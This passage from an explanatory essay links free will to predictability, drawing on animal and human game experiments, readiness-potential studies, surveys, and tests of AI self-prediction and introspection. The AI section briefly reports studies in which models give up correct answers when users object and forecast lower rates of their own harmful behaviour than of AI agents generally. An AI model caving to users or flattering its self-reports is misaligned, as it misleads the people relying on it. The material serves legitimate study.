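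- The weak predictor looked for biases in what a rat did after its recent choices and rewards, but reacted only to large ones. It was similar to the most capable opponent in the monkey experiment.
- The medium predictor used the same method but reacted to any bias.
- The strong predictor used machine learning to combine many faint trends into a single prediction.

In their first session against the weak predictor, 12 rats earned rewards on an average of 41.6% of trials. With practice, some earned rewards on up to 60% of trials, significantly more than the 50% expected from random choices, so these rats had learned something about how the computer made its predictions.

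The researchers also tested the medium and strong predictors on the first-session choices rats had made against the weak predictor. With those choices, the rats would have earned only 34.4% against the medium predictor and 30.6% against the strong one. But rats that actually played the stronger predictors earned about as much in their first session as the other rats had against the weak one, because their choices contained fewer patterns.

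The rats might have achieved this by modelling the computer more cleverly or by giving up on modelling it. To find out which, the researchers secretly changed the game so that the sequence left-left-right always earned a reward and other choices earned one only occasionally. A rat that chose at random would earn a reward on about 16% of trials, while one that kept repeating the sequence would earn one on 33%.

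Rats that had played against the medium predictor discovered the pattern, and by their third session they did about as well as rats with more than 15 sessions of practice. Rats that had played against the strong predictor did no better than chance, although in the first session they had produced the pattern by accident about as often as the other group. They seemed to have stopped learning from their rewards.

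### The brain pathway behind the switch

Tervo and colleagues traced this change to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps animals act on what they have learned about their surroundings. When the researchers temporarily silenced this area and its neighbours with a drug, rats that knew the hidden pattern stopped using it, and their reward rate fell from 25.1% to 16.7%.

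Silencing the region had the opposite effect on rats playing against the medium predictor, whose reward rate rose from 44.5% to 47.6%. Their attempts to outguess the computer had been making them more predictable. Silencing the region made no difference to rats playing against the strong predictor, which suggests that they had stopped relying on it.

The anterior cingulate cortex receives the chemical noradrenaline from the locus coeruleus, a small group of nerve cells deep in the brain. The researchers genetically altered these cells so that a drug could increase or decrease their signals to the cortex. They then had the rats play the hidden-pattern game.

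| Previous opponent | Signal from the locus coeruleus | Reward rate in third session |
|---|---|---|
| Medium predictor | Unaltered | 23.8% |
| Medium predictor | Increased | 12.7% |
| Strong predictor | Unaltered | 14.5% |
| Strong predictor | Decreased | 22.2% |

Increasing the signal stopped rats from learning a pattern they would normally have found, and decreasing it let rats resume learning after the strong predictor had made them stop. The altered groups had only five rats each, but effects in both directions are good evidence that the pathway controls the switch. Increasing the signal also raised the reward rate of rats still playing the medium predictor from 41.4% to 48.3%.

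Against the strong predictor, the rats eventually earned a reward about 48% of the time, slightly but reliably less than they would have earned by choosing at random. Tervo and colleagues call this behaviour effectively stochastic and accept that no experiment could prove it is truly random. Zenil and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take to produce the rats' choices and found that the choices always ended up about as complex as the competitor's. This may mean that rats do only as much work as they need to against a given opponent, but the estimate is indirect and gives little evidence about what happens inside a rat.

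The experiment is a problem for the view that being hard to predict makes an agent free. The rats were hardest to predict when they had stopped using what they knew, and in that state they missed an easy way to get more food. Tervo and colleagues compare this state to learned helplessness, in which an animal that has repeatedly failed to control what happens to it stops trying, and hardly anyone would say that learned helplessness makes an animal freer.

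This is less of a problem for Agüera y Arcas, who already treats random behaviour and modelling an opponent as different ways to avoid prediction. But in his account of Jesse's decision, randomness and modelling work together, whereas in these rats they were closer to alternatives, since the rats chose randomly when modelling failed.

### A chased mouse and a hunting spider

In 2024 Alexander Lai and colleagues had mice cross an arena full of obstacles while a robot chased them and puffed air at them. The mice took more varied routes, peeked out from behind obstacles, and sometimes seemed to lure the robot towards them before running. Antikythera says that the mice outsmart the robot "using theory of mind".

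The mice clearly kept track of the robot and responded flexibly to it, which is more than a cockroach does when it runs from a puff of wind. But the experiment doesn't show that they represented what the robot saw or wanted, because a mouse could learn just that approaching the robot makes it move, which opens a path to the exit. A better test would be to change what the robot could see while keeping its movements the same, and check whether the mouse took advantage of the change.

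The same problem arises with the web-plucking spider *Portia*. In the laboratory, it can learn signals that work on species it would never meet in the wild, so it can't be relying entirely on inherited routines. It also seems to move when wind shakes the web and hides the vibrations the spider makes. In 1996 Stimson Wilcox and colleagues tested this by disturbing webs artificially, and found that *Portia* advanced further during the disturbances.

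The way *Portia* hunts is good evidence that it predicts how its prey will behave. It is much weaker evidence that *Portia* represents what the prey believes, and weaker still that it knows how it looks to the prey. According to Antikythera, *Portia* shows an awareness of what its victim does and doesn't know, but a spider could get the same results by advancing whenever the web shakes and repeating any signal that brings the prey closer.

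### People against machines and each other

In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger at Bell Laboratories built a machine that played a version of matching pennies against his colleagues. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%, far more than luck would explain. His colleague Claude Shannon then built a simpler one. It distinguished eight situations (2 × 2 × 2), based on whether the player had won each of the last two rounds and whether he had changed his choice between them. For each situation, it recorded whether the player had repeated or changed his choice the last two times it arose. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

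A player who knows this rule can beat Shannon's machine. Suppose he has changed his choice twice in a given situation. The machine predicts that he will change again, so he repeats his choice and wins. The next time the situation arises, there is no pattern to follow, so the machine guesses and he has a 50% chance of winning. If he repeats his choice again, the machine will next predict a third repeat, so he can win by changing. He wins 75% of rounds in the long run this way, although few people could keep track of all eight situations in their heads.

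People who try to produce a random sequence of heads and tails usually alternate too often. In 1992 Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu compared people who had to imitate 150 tosses of a coin with people who played 150 rounds of matching pennies against each other. The choices made in the game were closer to random, though not perfectly random.

Competition may help people act randomly because patterns make a player easier to beat, or because players stop trying to make a sequence look random. A player could also become less predictable by reacting to a partly random opponent, since some of the opponent's randomness would carry over into his own choices. The experiment shows that people become more random when they gain by it, but not whether they do so by thinking about what the opponent expects.

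Professional athletes can be even harder to predict. In 2003 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta reported that footballers taking penalties scored about equally often whichever side they chose, and that a player's earlier kicks did not help predict his next one. In 2001, however, Mark Walker and John Wooders found that top tennis players changed the direction of their serves too often for the serves to be random.

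People can also combine modelling with random choice. Kikumoto and Mayr (2019), in *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, ran five experiments based on matching pennies. In most of them, people played simulated opponents that switched between two options at rates from 20% to 80%. If an opponent switches 80% of the time, a player who wins by matching should switch after a win and stay after a loss, because the opponent will probably switch.

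After a win, people adjusted to how often the opponent switched, but after a loss they adjusted much less and switched about half the time whoever they were playing. Giving them a second to think instead of 0.3 seconds made no difference, so they weren't just too rushed to adjust. Pairs of people playing each other showed a similar but weaker pattern. Electrical activity recorded from the scalp also contained information about the opponent's strategy after wins but almost none after losses.

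Like Tervo's rats, the people in these experiments seem to have abandoned a model when it failed, though for one round at a time. The simulated opponents never reacted to people's choices, so choosing at random didn't protect them and gave up a chance to exploit the opponent. People may have been following a general rule of taking a loss as a sign that their model was wrong. They probably weren't working out after each loss that this opponent was trying to predict them.

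### Whether learning and noise explain the results

A sceptic can explain much of this without theory of mind. An animal that repeats whatever has worked, with some random variation, will become harder to exploit as its opponent improves, because the opponent stops rewarding its habits. The researchers explained the monkeys' choices in a similar way.

Tervo and colleagues tested a similar explanation by simulating simple learners that estimated the value of going left or right after each sequence of recent choices. The learners that did reasonably well against the strong predictor also discovered the hidden pattern. No setting made them do as well as the rats against the predictor and as badly on the pattern, unless the researchers stopped giving them feedback. However, these learners always took the option with the highest estimate, including a bonus for exploring, so the test didn't cover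 learners that choose partly at random. The researchers still explain the rats' behaviour as a mix of learning and chance, but they propose that noradrenaline adjusts the balance in the brain and can reduce the influence of what the animal has learned.

Even a rat that wins 60% of the time against the weak predictor doesn't need theory of mind. It could learn that going right usually gives a reward after two rewarded visits to the left, without considering that something is trying to predict it. Similarly, the people who adjusted to an opponent's switching rate could have been tracking a pattern in a machine's choices.

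Better evidence comes from an experiment that Marie Devaine, Guillaume Hollard and Jean Daunizeau published in 2014 alongside their simulations of how theory of mind evolves. People played repeatedly against computer programs with different orders of theory of mind. They believed they were either playing hide-and-seek against another person or gambling in a casino. The programs and the rules for winning were the same in both cases. Against the programs with theory of mind, people won when they thought they had a human opponent but lost when they thought they were gambling.

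A learner that considers only its past choices and rewards should do equally well whether the task is described as a game against a person or as gambling. Models with theory of mind explained people's choices best in the social version but not in the gambling version. People may have paid more attention when they thought they were playing a person, but extra attention alone would not explain this difference. The result is the strongest evidence here that modelling another mind helps people to compete, though the researchers only inferred the modelling from people's choices.

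Devaine and colleagues used a similar method with other primates in 2017. They tested 39 animals, including lemurs, macaques, gorillas and chimpanzees, in games that a familiar keeper played on behalf of a computer program. The most sophisticated animals showed only a precursor of theory of mind. Species with larger brains were more likely to have this precursor, and the size of their social groups mattered less. This is a further problem for the social brain hypothesis, although 39 animals is a small sample for comparing seven species.

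Chimpanzees can nevertheless be very good at avoiding exploitation. In 2014 Christopher Martin and colleagues had them compete in pairs at versions of matching pennies. The chimpanzees chose each option at very close to the optimal frequency in game theory, and came closer to it than people did in comparable experiments. Even if people have a more sophisticated theory of mind than chimpanzees, it doesn't always make them better at mixing their choices. A person who looks for patterns in an opponent's play may create patterns in her own, as the rats did against the medium predictor.

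## Predicting choices from brain activity, and what people think prediction shows

The opponents in those games could use only a player's past choices and rewards to predict the next choice. Neuroscientists can also look for signs of a choice in the brain, and several experiments seem to show that brain activity reveals what people will do before they have consciously decided. People often cite these experiments as evidence against free will.

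### Libet's clock

A slow change in the brain's electrical activity begins a second or more before a person moves voluntarily. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported this change in 1965, and neuroscientists call it the readiness potential. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked whether people are already aware of wanting to move when the readiness potential starts.

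Participants watched a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and averaged it over 40 movements at a time. Five people provided enough data.

When people said that all 40 movements had been spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the time at which they reported wanting to move, and the movement came about 200 milliseconds after that time. When people had planned some of the movements, the readiness potential began about 800 milliseconds before the reported time. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously.

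The result depends on people judging the time of a wish to within a fraction of a second. To check their accuracy, the researchers gave them faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable moments and asked when they felt them. But a wish to move may not have a definite start, as a pulse does. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, 2026) adds that people who report a wish after moving may place it too close to the movement.

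According to *The performance of mind*, Libet's participants had already consciously decided to move, and only their awareness of the exact moment came late. Similarly, a passenger may decide to get off at the next stop and then stand up without choosing exactly when.

Libet thought that a person could still veto a movement after the readiness potential had begun. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues had people try to press a button before a red light came on. A computer monitored their brain activity and turned on the light when it detected a readiness potential. People could cancel the movement if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before it would have started, so the readiness potential doesn't commit anyone to moving. But these people stopped because they saw a light, and a veto made without any such signal would presumably have causes in the brain too.

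### Predicting left or right

The readiness potential shows at most that a movement is coming. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues tried to predict which of two movements a person would make. Twelve people lay in a brain scanner and watched a letter that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They usually reported deciding within the second before the press.

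The researchers trained a program to recognise patterns of brain activity that went with left and right presses, then tested it on presses not used in training. A region at the very front of the brain contained information about the choice seven seconds before people said they had made it. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind nerve cell activity, so the researchers estimated the true lead at up to ten seconds.

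The early predictions were only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) gives an accuracy of 60% for a later experiment by the team behind those predictions, in which people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, and describes the accuracy for button presses as similar. In matching pennies, such a scanner would help an opponent only as much as knowing that a player shows heads 60% of the time. Measured in bits, a forecast with 60% accuracy removes about 3% of the uncertainty about a choice between two equally likely options.

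Recordings from inside the brain predict choices more accurately, but much closer to the movement. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from single nerve cells in patients with electrodes implanted for epilepsy. They could predict with more than 80% accuracy that a patient was about to decide to move, 700 milliseconds before the time the patient gave for the decision.

Habits could also produce 60% accuracy. If a man switches buttons on 60% of trials, anyone who remembers his last press can predict the next one with that accuracy. A program could do the same by picking up traces of the last press in his brain. Lages and colleagues suspect that something like this happened. The original team had found no obvious pattern in people's sequences of presses. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014) reply in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* that the signals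 fit the next choice better than the last one.

Even if they are right, the early signal may be only a slight bias towards one button. In a 2008 press release on idw, a German science news service, the team warned that they had not yet tested whether people could reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared. A brother who knows his sister's taste in ice cream can predict her order days ahead, and far more accurately than the brain signal predicts a button press, yet nobody concludes that she didn't choose it.

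### Noise that crosses a threshold

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the readiness potential might not reflect a decision at all. In their model, a person moves when some fluctuating brain activity, *x*, reaches a threshold. Over each short interval Δ*t*, it changes by

(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + random noise

*I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, present because the person has agreed to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which the activity leaks away. Without noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*, where the push and the leak cancel out. If that level is below the threshold, the person moves only when noise raises *x* to the threshold.

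Averaging makes these accidents look like a deliberate build-up. Suppose a meteorologist takes the first 30-degree day of every summer and averages the temperatures in the week before it. The average will climb steadily towards 30, even if nothing a week earlier had made the hot day inevitable, because she has left out the weeks that warmed and then cooled without reaching 30. Libet's method is selective in the same way, since it includes brain activity only when a movement follows.

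Schurger and his colleagues tested the model by interrupting people with clicks at random times and asking them to press a button as fast as they could. If activity constantly drifts up and down, people should respond fastest when it is already close to the threshold. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up like the readiness potential, even though nobody could have been preparing for the clicks.

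On this view, the decision to move at that moment happens when the activity crosses the threshold, close to when people say they decided. But other models fit too. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) discuss one in which activity rises in a straight line at a speed that varies from trial to trial. This model also reproduces the shape of the readiness potential and how long people wait, and the start of the rise doesn't mark an unconscious decision in it either.

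If Schurger's model is correct, Libet's experiment is much weaker evidence against free will, but flicking a finger still isn't a good example of freedom, because its timing depends partly on noise, like the moth's fluttering.

### Choices that matter

The model implies that noise should matter less when people have a reason to prefer one option. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this by showing 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, people chose which charity they would like to receive $1,000. In others, they pressed either button and both charities got $500.

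People took an average of 2.3 seconds over the choices that mattered and 1.0 second over the arbitrary ones. Their choices that mattered agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time, against 52% for the arbitrary ones. The researchers found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary presses but none before the choices that mattered. This difference remained when they compared the people who were quickest at the choices that mattered with those who were slowest at the arbitrary presses, so longer decision times don't fully explain it. But the experiment was small, and it gave only moderate statistical evidence that the readiness potential was completely absent.

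Newer work shows that the readiness potential isn't limited to pointless movements. Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Generated Action Sequences*, had people move coloured balls between pegs to match a target arrangement. In a comparison condition, people saw no target and made the moves marked on the screen. The readiness potential was stronger when people worked out the moves themselves. The difference was greatest before the first move, when they had the most to plan, and had disappeared by the last.

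The puzzle result doesn't directly contradict the charity experiment, because Seghezzi and Haggard compared planned moves with instructed ones, not with arbitrary ones. The charity choosers also responded as soon as they could to two names on a screen, while the puzzle solvers had to plan a sequence. But the puzzle result means the readiness potential can't be merely a sign that somebody is acting without a reason. In the puzzle, it seems to reflect planning.

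Researchers also disagree about whether people can notice this activity in themselves. Gavenas and colleagues played a tone while people waited to press a key, told them to stop, and asked whether they had been preparing to move. The build-up before the tone was no stronger when people said yes than when they said no. It appeared only when the tone came too late for people to stop, and earlier experiments may have found a link between the build-up and people's answers because they included such cases.

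Huang and colleagues used a more natural task, in which people typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. When a tone interrupted them, they said whether they had been about to type a word and, if so, which one. The researchers estimated that people become aware of what they are about to do more than a second beforehand, several times earlier than in Libet's experiment. They also found that activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger before tones that interrupted an intention. People may notice an intention to type "giraffe" more easily than an intention to press the same key again, though the methods differ in too many ways to be sure.

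### What the tasks leave out

Libet and colleagues told people to let the urge to move appear "on its own at any time without any preplanning". Soon and colleagues also asked people to avoid planning, and they recruited volunteers who naturally pressed the two buttons about equally often. Participants had no reason to prefer the left button to the right, or moving now to moving later. Their choices had no consequences for themselves or others, and nobody else was trying to predict what they would choose.

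These experiments therefore excluded almost all of the imagining and comparing that the social-predictive account calls free will. A person who presses a button on impulse doesn't have to consider anything like Céline's feelings or a missed flight, so the timing of her impulse is little evidence of how Jesse decides. *The “free will” experiment* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010) quotes John-Dylan Haynes, the senior researcher on the button experiment, acknowledging that decisions about which house to buy or which job to take are hard to study in a scanner.

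The charity experiment restored reasons and consequences to the choices, but participants did not have to consider what another person expected. A better test of the account would use choices that depend on someone else's beliefs, such as whether to trust a partner who is deciding whether to trust you.

Even if researchers could predict such choices from brain activity, they might be detecting the person's deliberation, so their success wouldn't show that deliberation is useless. The account would face a serious problem if researchers found that the outcome was settled before the person began to consider her options, and that considering them made no difference. The experiments in which people pressed buttons or moved their wrists don't show this.

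### Surveys about perfect prediction

Some scientists say that perfect prediction would overturn the ordinary idea of free will. Surveys can test whether ordinary people agree. In 2005 Eddy Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner asked people to imagine a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the exact state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at a particular time in 2195, and he does. Of those who read this story, 76% said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83% of those asked about blame said he deserved it. When the computer instead predicted that he would save a child, 68% said he acted freely, and when it predicted that he would go jogging, 79% said so.

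In 2014 Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter tested a scenario with a brain scanner instead of a supercomputer. In it, a woman called Jill wears a cap that lets neuroscientists predict all her decisions, including how she will vote, with perfect accuracy. Most people still said that she acted of her own free will. They usually changed their minds only if the neuroscientists could also alter her decisions. People seem to worry much more about manipulation than about prediction, which is the distinction Dennett drew in reply to Pereboom.

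Other surveys suggest the opposite. In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which every event, including every human decision, is completely caused by earlier events. They asked some people whether anyone in this universe could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. They told others about Bill, a man in the same universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of this group, 72% said Bill was fully responsible.

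Nichols and Knobe suggested that anger at Bill distorts people's judgement. In another experiment with the same universe, 64% held a rapist responsible, but only 23% held a tax cheat responsible. However, when Adam Feltz and Florian Cova combined many such studies in 2014, they found that emotion had only a small effect, so it can't explain much of the gap.

The wording may explain more, because the bank robbery story mentions a prediction, while Nichols and Knobe's description emphasises that earlier events cause each decision. People may mind earlier events causing their actions even if they don't mind being predictable.

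### Whether people accept the story

Incompatibilists object that many respondents reject the determinism in these stories without saying so. A reader told that the computer is never wrong may still think that Jeremy could have changed his mind and proved the computer wrong. If so, her answer that he acted freely is not evidence about whether freedom is compatible with determinism.

Good evidence supports this objection. Six experiments reported in 2017 by David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and Nichols suggest that people bring a belief in undetermined choices into stories about perfect brain scanners. In 2020 the same three researchers and Nadelhoffer re-examined two well-known studies that seemed to show that most people are compatibilists, and found that this mistake largely explained participants' answers.

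In the original bank robbery study, 67% of people said that Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank. They may have rejected the determinism in the story. Or they may have meant that he wouldn't have robbed the bank if he had wanted not to, which is how classical compatibilists understand "could have chosen not to."

People can misunderstand determinism in the opposite direction too. Nahmias and Dylan Murray found that those who say determinism rules out free will often confuse it with fatalism, thinking it means that a person's beliefs, desires and decisions have no effect on what she does. Together, these results suggest that few people have a settled view about determinism that a short story could reveal. The surveys are better evidence about prediction, because most people who read about a perfectly predicted choice still call it free, whatever they think makes the prediction possible.

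Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries in 2019. Most held wrongdoers responsible even when they couldn't have done otherwise, but people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that determinism rules out free will.

### How people see their own futures

In 2010 Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that people consider their own pasts and futures less predictable than their peers'. People also thought that more paths, both good and bad, were open to them than to their peers, so they were not just flattering themselves. And they thought that intentions and desires would do more to determine their own behaviour than to determine other people's.

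This is roughly what one would expect if people model themselves differently from how they model others. A woman choosing a career has to keep several possible futures in mind for herself, but she can describe her roommate simply as "the sort of person who ends up working in a bank."

However, people can't all be right that they are less predictable than their peers, since each of them is somebody else's peer. They could all be right only in the weaker sense that each finds herself harder to predict than she finds the others. A study by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) gives this some support. Before a charity sale, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil, and on average they guessed that 56% of their fellow students would, but only 43% did. The students predicted one another better than they predicted themselves, apparently because they relied too much on their own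 good intentions.

Pronin and Kugler's result is therefore some evidence that people model themselves and others differently, but it doesn't show that their own futures really are more open. The students in the daffodil study were confident about what they would do, but they were wrong.

### Philosophers' views, and judgements about machines

In the latest PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers carried out in 2020, about 59% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards compatibilism about free will, 19% towards libertarianism, and 11% towards the view that we have no free will. The share of compatibilists had barely changed since 2009. Philosophers have considered the arguments about determinism, so their answers are less likely to reflect a misunderstanding. But most of those surveyed were trained in the same English-speaking tradition.

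People's judgements about machines help show which abilities they associate with free will. In 2014 Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle asked people about several agents, including ordinary humans and advanced robots. The free will and blame people ascribed to an agent depended strongly on whether they thought it could make choices, and hardly at all on whether they thought it had a soul. In 2020 Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall described to participants humanoid robots that behaved much like people. Participants ascribed more free will to the robots if they thought the robots had conscious experiences, particularly emotions.

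In 2010 Adam Waytz and colleagues asked people to rate gadgets, describing some as unpredictable. Those gadgets got higher scores on a scale that covered free will, intentions, consciousness and emotions. This is the reverse of how people react to Fabre's wasp, and it supports Agüera y Arcas's claim about how agents look to observers. But a gadget such as a rolling alarm clock doesn't gain free will just because its owner can't predict what it will do.

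Surveys about language models have asked about consciousness more often than about free will. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that about two-thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some conscious experience, and that people who used it more often were more likely to think so. If the results about robots carry over, people who attribute experience to a language model should also be more likely to say it has free will. But someone could think that a system feels something and still believe that its makers control everything it does, so researchers would need to ask about free will directly.

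Surveys can settle how people use the term "free will". They can refute a philosopher's claim that everyone thinks predictability rules it out, and they can show that feelings matter to many people's idea of freedom in ways the social-predictive account doesn't explain. But they can't settle whether anyone has free will. If people mean that their choices are undetermined, whether they have it depends partly on physics, and a majority could easily be wrong about that. If they mean that they can consider their options and act on their reasons, it depends on what goes on in their minds when they decide, which psychologists have to study.

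## Tests of self-prediction, modelling of others and randomness in AI systems

Researchers can test a language model in ways they could never test a person. They can run it a thousand times from the same starting point, alter its internal state mid-sentence, or train a second model on a record of what it did. A language model is a program that continues text, trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Much of that writing describes people predicting themselves and outwitting each other, so a model can write convincingly about these abilities without having them. A useful test is therefore one that a model can't pass just by imitating that writing well.

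### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its neural network calculates a probability for every possible next token, and separate software picks one.

Engineers control how random the choice of token is with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the network gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%. At a temperature of 1, the software uses those probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and at 2 they become 55% and 45%. At 0, the software always picks the more likely token.

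A language model's random picks of tokens usually come from a pseudorandom generator, so someone who fixes the seed can repeat them. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang, a program for running models, now lets users set a seed for each request, which makes the output repeatable even at temperatures above 0.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, where it picks nothing at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace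 as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

The cause was rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same thing happens with the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 1,000 to get 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. When the researchers made the order the same for every number of requests, all 1,000 texts were identical.

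*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the processors can also change a model's answers. The effect is largest in models that reason at length before answering, because a tiny rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the reasoning. This is a form of dynamical instability, which Agüera y Arcas lists as one of the four ingredients of free will, although here a rounding error grows rather than a passing thought.

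All this variation is unpredictable to the user, but none of it has to be random in the strict sense.

### Running a copy

Anyone who has a model's parameters, the numbers set by training, can forecast its answer by running a copy with the same input and random seed, and with the arithmetic done in the same order. In principle, this forecast is always right. The forecaster doesn't need to know what the model represents or why it answers as it does.

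Nobody can do this with a person, because it would require recording the state of a whole brain in enough detail to reproduce it. If Aaronson's speculation about quantum states is right, even that would not be enough.

Predicting a model by running a copy of it has practical limits. Companies keep the parameters of many leading models secret, so outsiders can't copy them. If a model searches the web, its copy has to receive exactly the same pages. And if the forecaster tells the model what the copy did, the forecast may fail, as it does with the counterpredictive lamp.

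A copy predicts a model by doing all the model's work again. It tells us nothing about whether the model represents itself.

### Whether a model can forecast its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour. If it can, the first model presumably has some information about itself that the second lacks, which researchers call privileged access.

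For example, the prompt "Near the summits of Mount" might lead a model to write "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers would ask the model to predict the second character of its answer to that prompt, and the correct reply would be "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Before special training, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer.

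The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of such questions, using its own behaviour as the answers. They trained GPT-4o to predict the same Llama model from the same number and kind of examples. On new types of prompt, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour hardly improved its predictions.

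In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no new questions about the model itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned earlier.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model partly works out its answer to the imagined prompt and then reports the second character. This would make the ability rather like running a small copy of oneself, and would explain why models failed to predict features of longer texts, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama's advantage in predicting itself disappeared when the question was whether it would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5%.

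*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model might predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, rather than because it introspects. A fairer comparison would use a second model that closely resembles the first.

Later results conflict. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to how they will behave, though success on one task doesn't reliably carry over to others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no sign of such access in two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained each model on claims about its own behaviour and on claims about the other's, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

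### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI in general

People usually want to predict a model's general tendencies, such as how often it will lie under pressure, rather than details such as the second letter of its next answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested forecasts of such tendencies in nine sets of situations. They used twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extra reasoning. In one set, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many academic subjects. They then calculated the correlation between the forecast and real rates across subjects, where 1 means the forecasts tracked the real rates perfectly and 0 means they didn't track them at all.

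| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given a record of its past behaviour | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
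| Other models' forecasts about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI in general. The models seem to have learned how AI assistants tend to behave, probably from text about such assistants, and to apply this to themselves. The frontier models did not clearly do better than the smaller ones, although the data can't rule out a small advantage.

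Asking about "you" did change the answers for harmful behaviours, where models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The students who overestimated how many of them would buy a daffodil made a similar mistake, though a model may just be describing itself the way its makers trained it to.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved some narrow self-forecasts but also changed the behaviour being forecast, so the models' answers partly described how they behaved before the training. Similarly, a newspaper's prediction of how many people will go to the beach can change how many go. A developer might have to train and measure a model repeatedly before its description of itself matched its behaviour.

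These results are consistent with each other if models can sometimes work out a short answer in advance but have no good summary of their tendencies. The summary matters more for the social-predictive account, because Jesse has to guess what sort of evening he would have on a bench in Vienna, and he can't do that by predicting a single word.

Even a model that passed all these tests might not use its forecasts when it chooses. Ainslie's dieter refuses the cake partly because of what she expects to do next week. To find out whether anything similar happens in a model, researchers would have to change only its forecast and see whether its behaviour changed. Training a model on its own record doesn't do this, because it may alter many other things too.

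### Noticing a planted concept

A self-model can also represent present states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could notice a change to their own internal activity. Anthropic first published the experiments in October 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity when it was asked about a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern that roughly stood for dust. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

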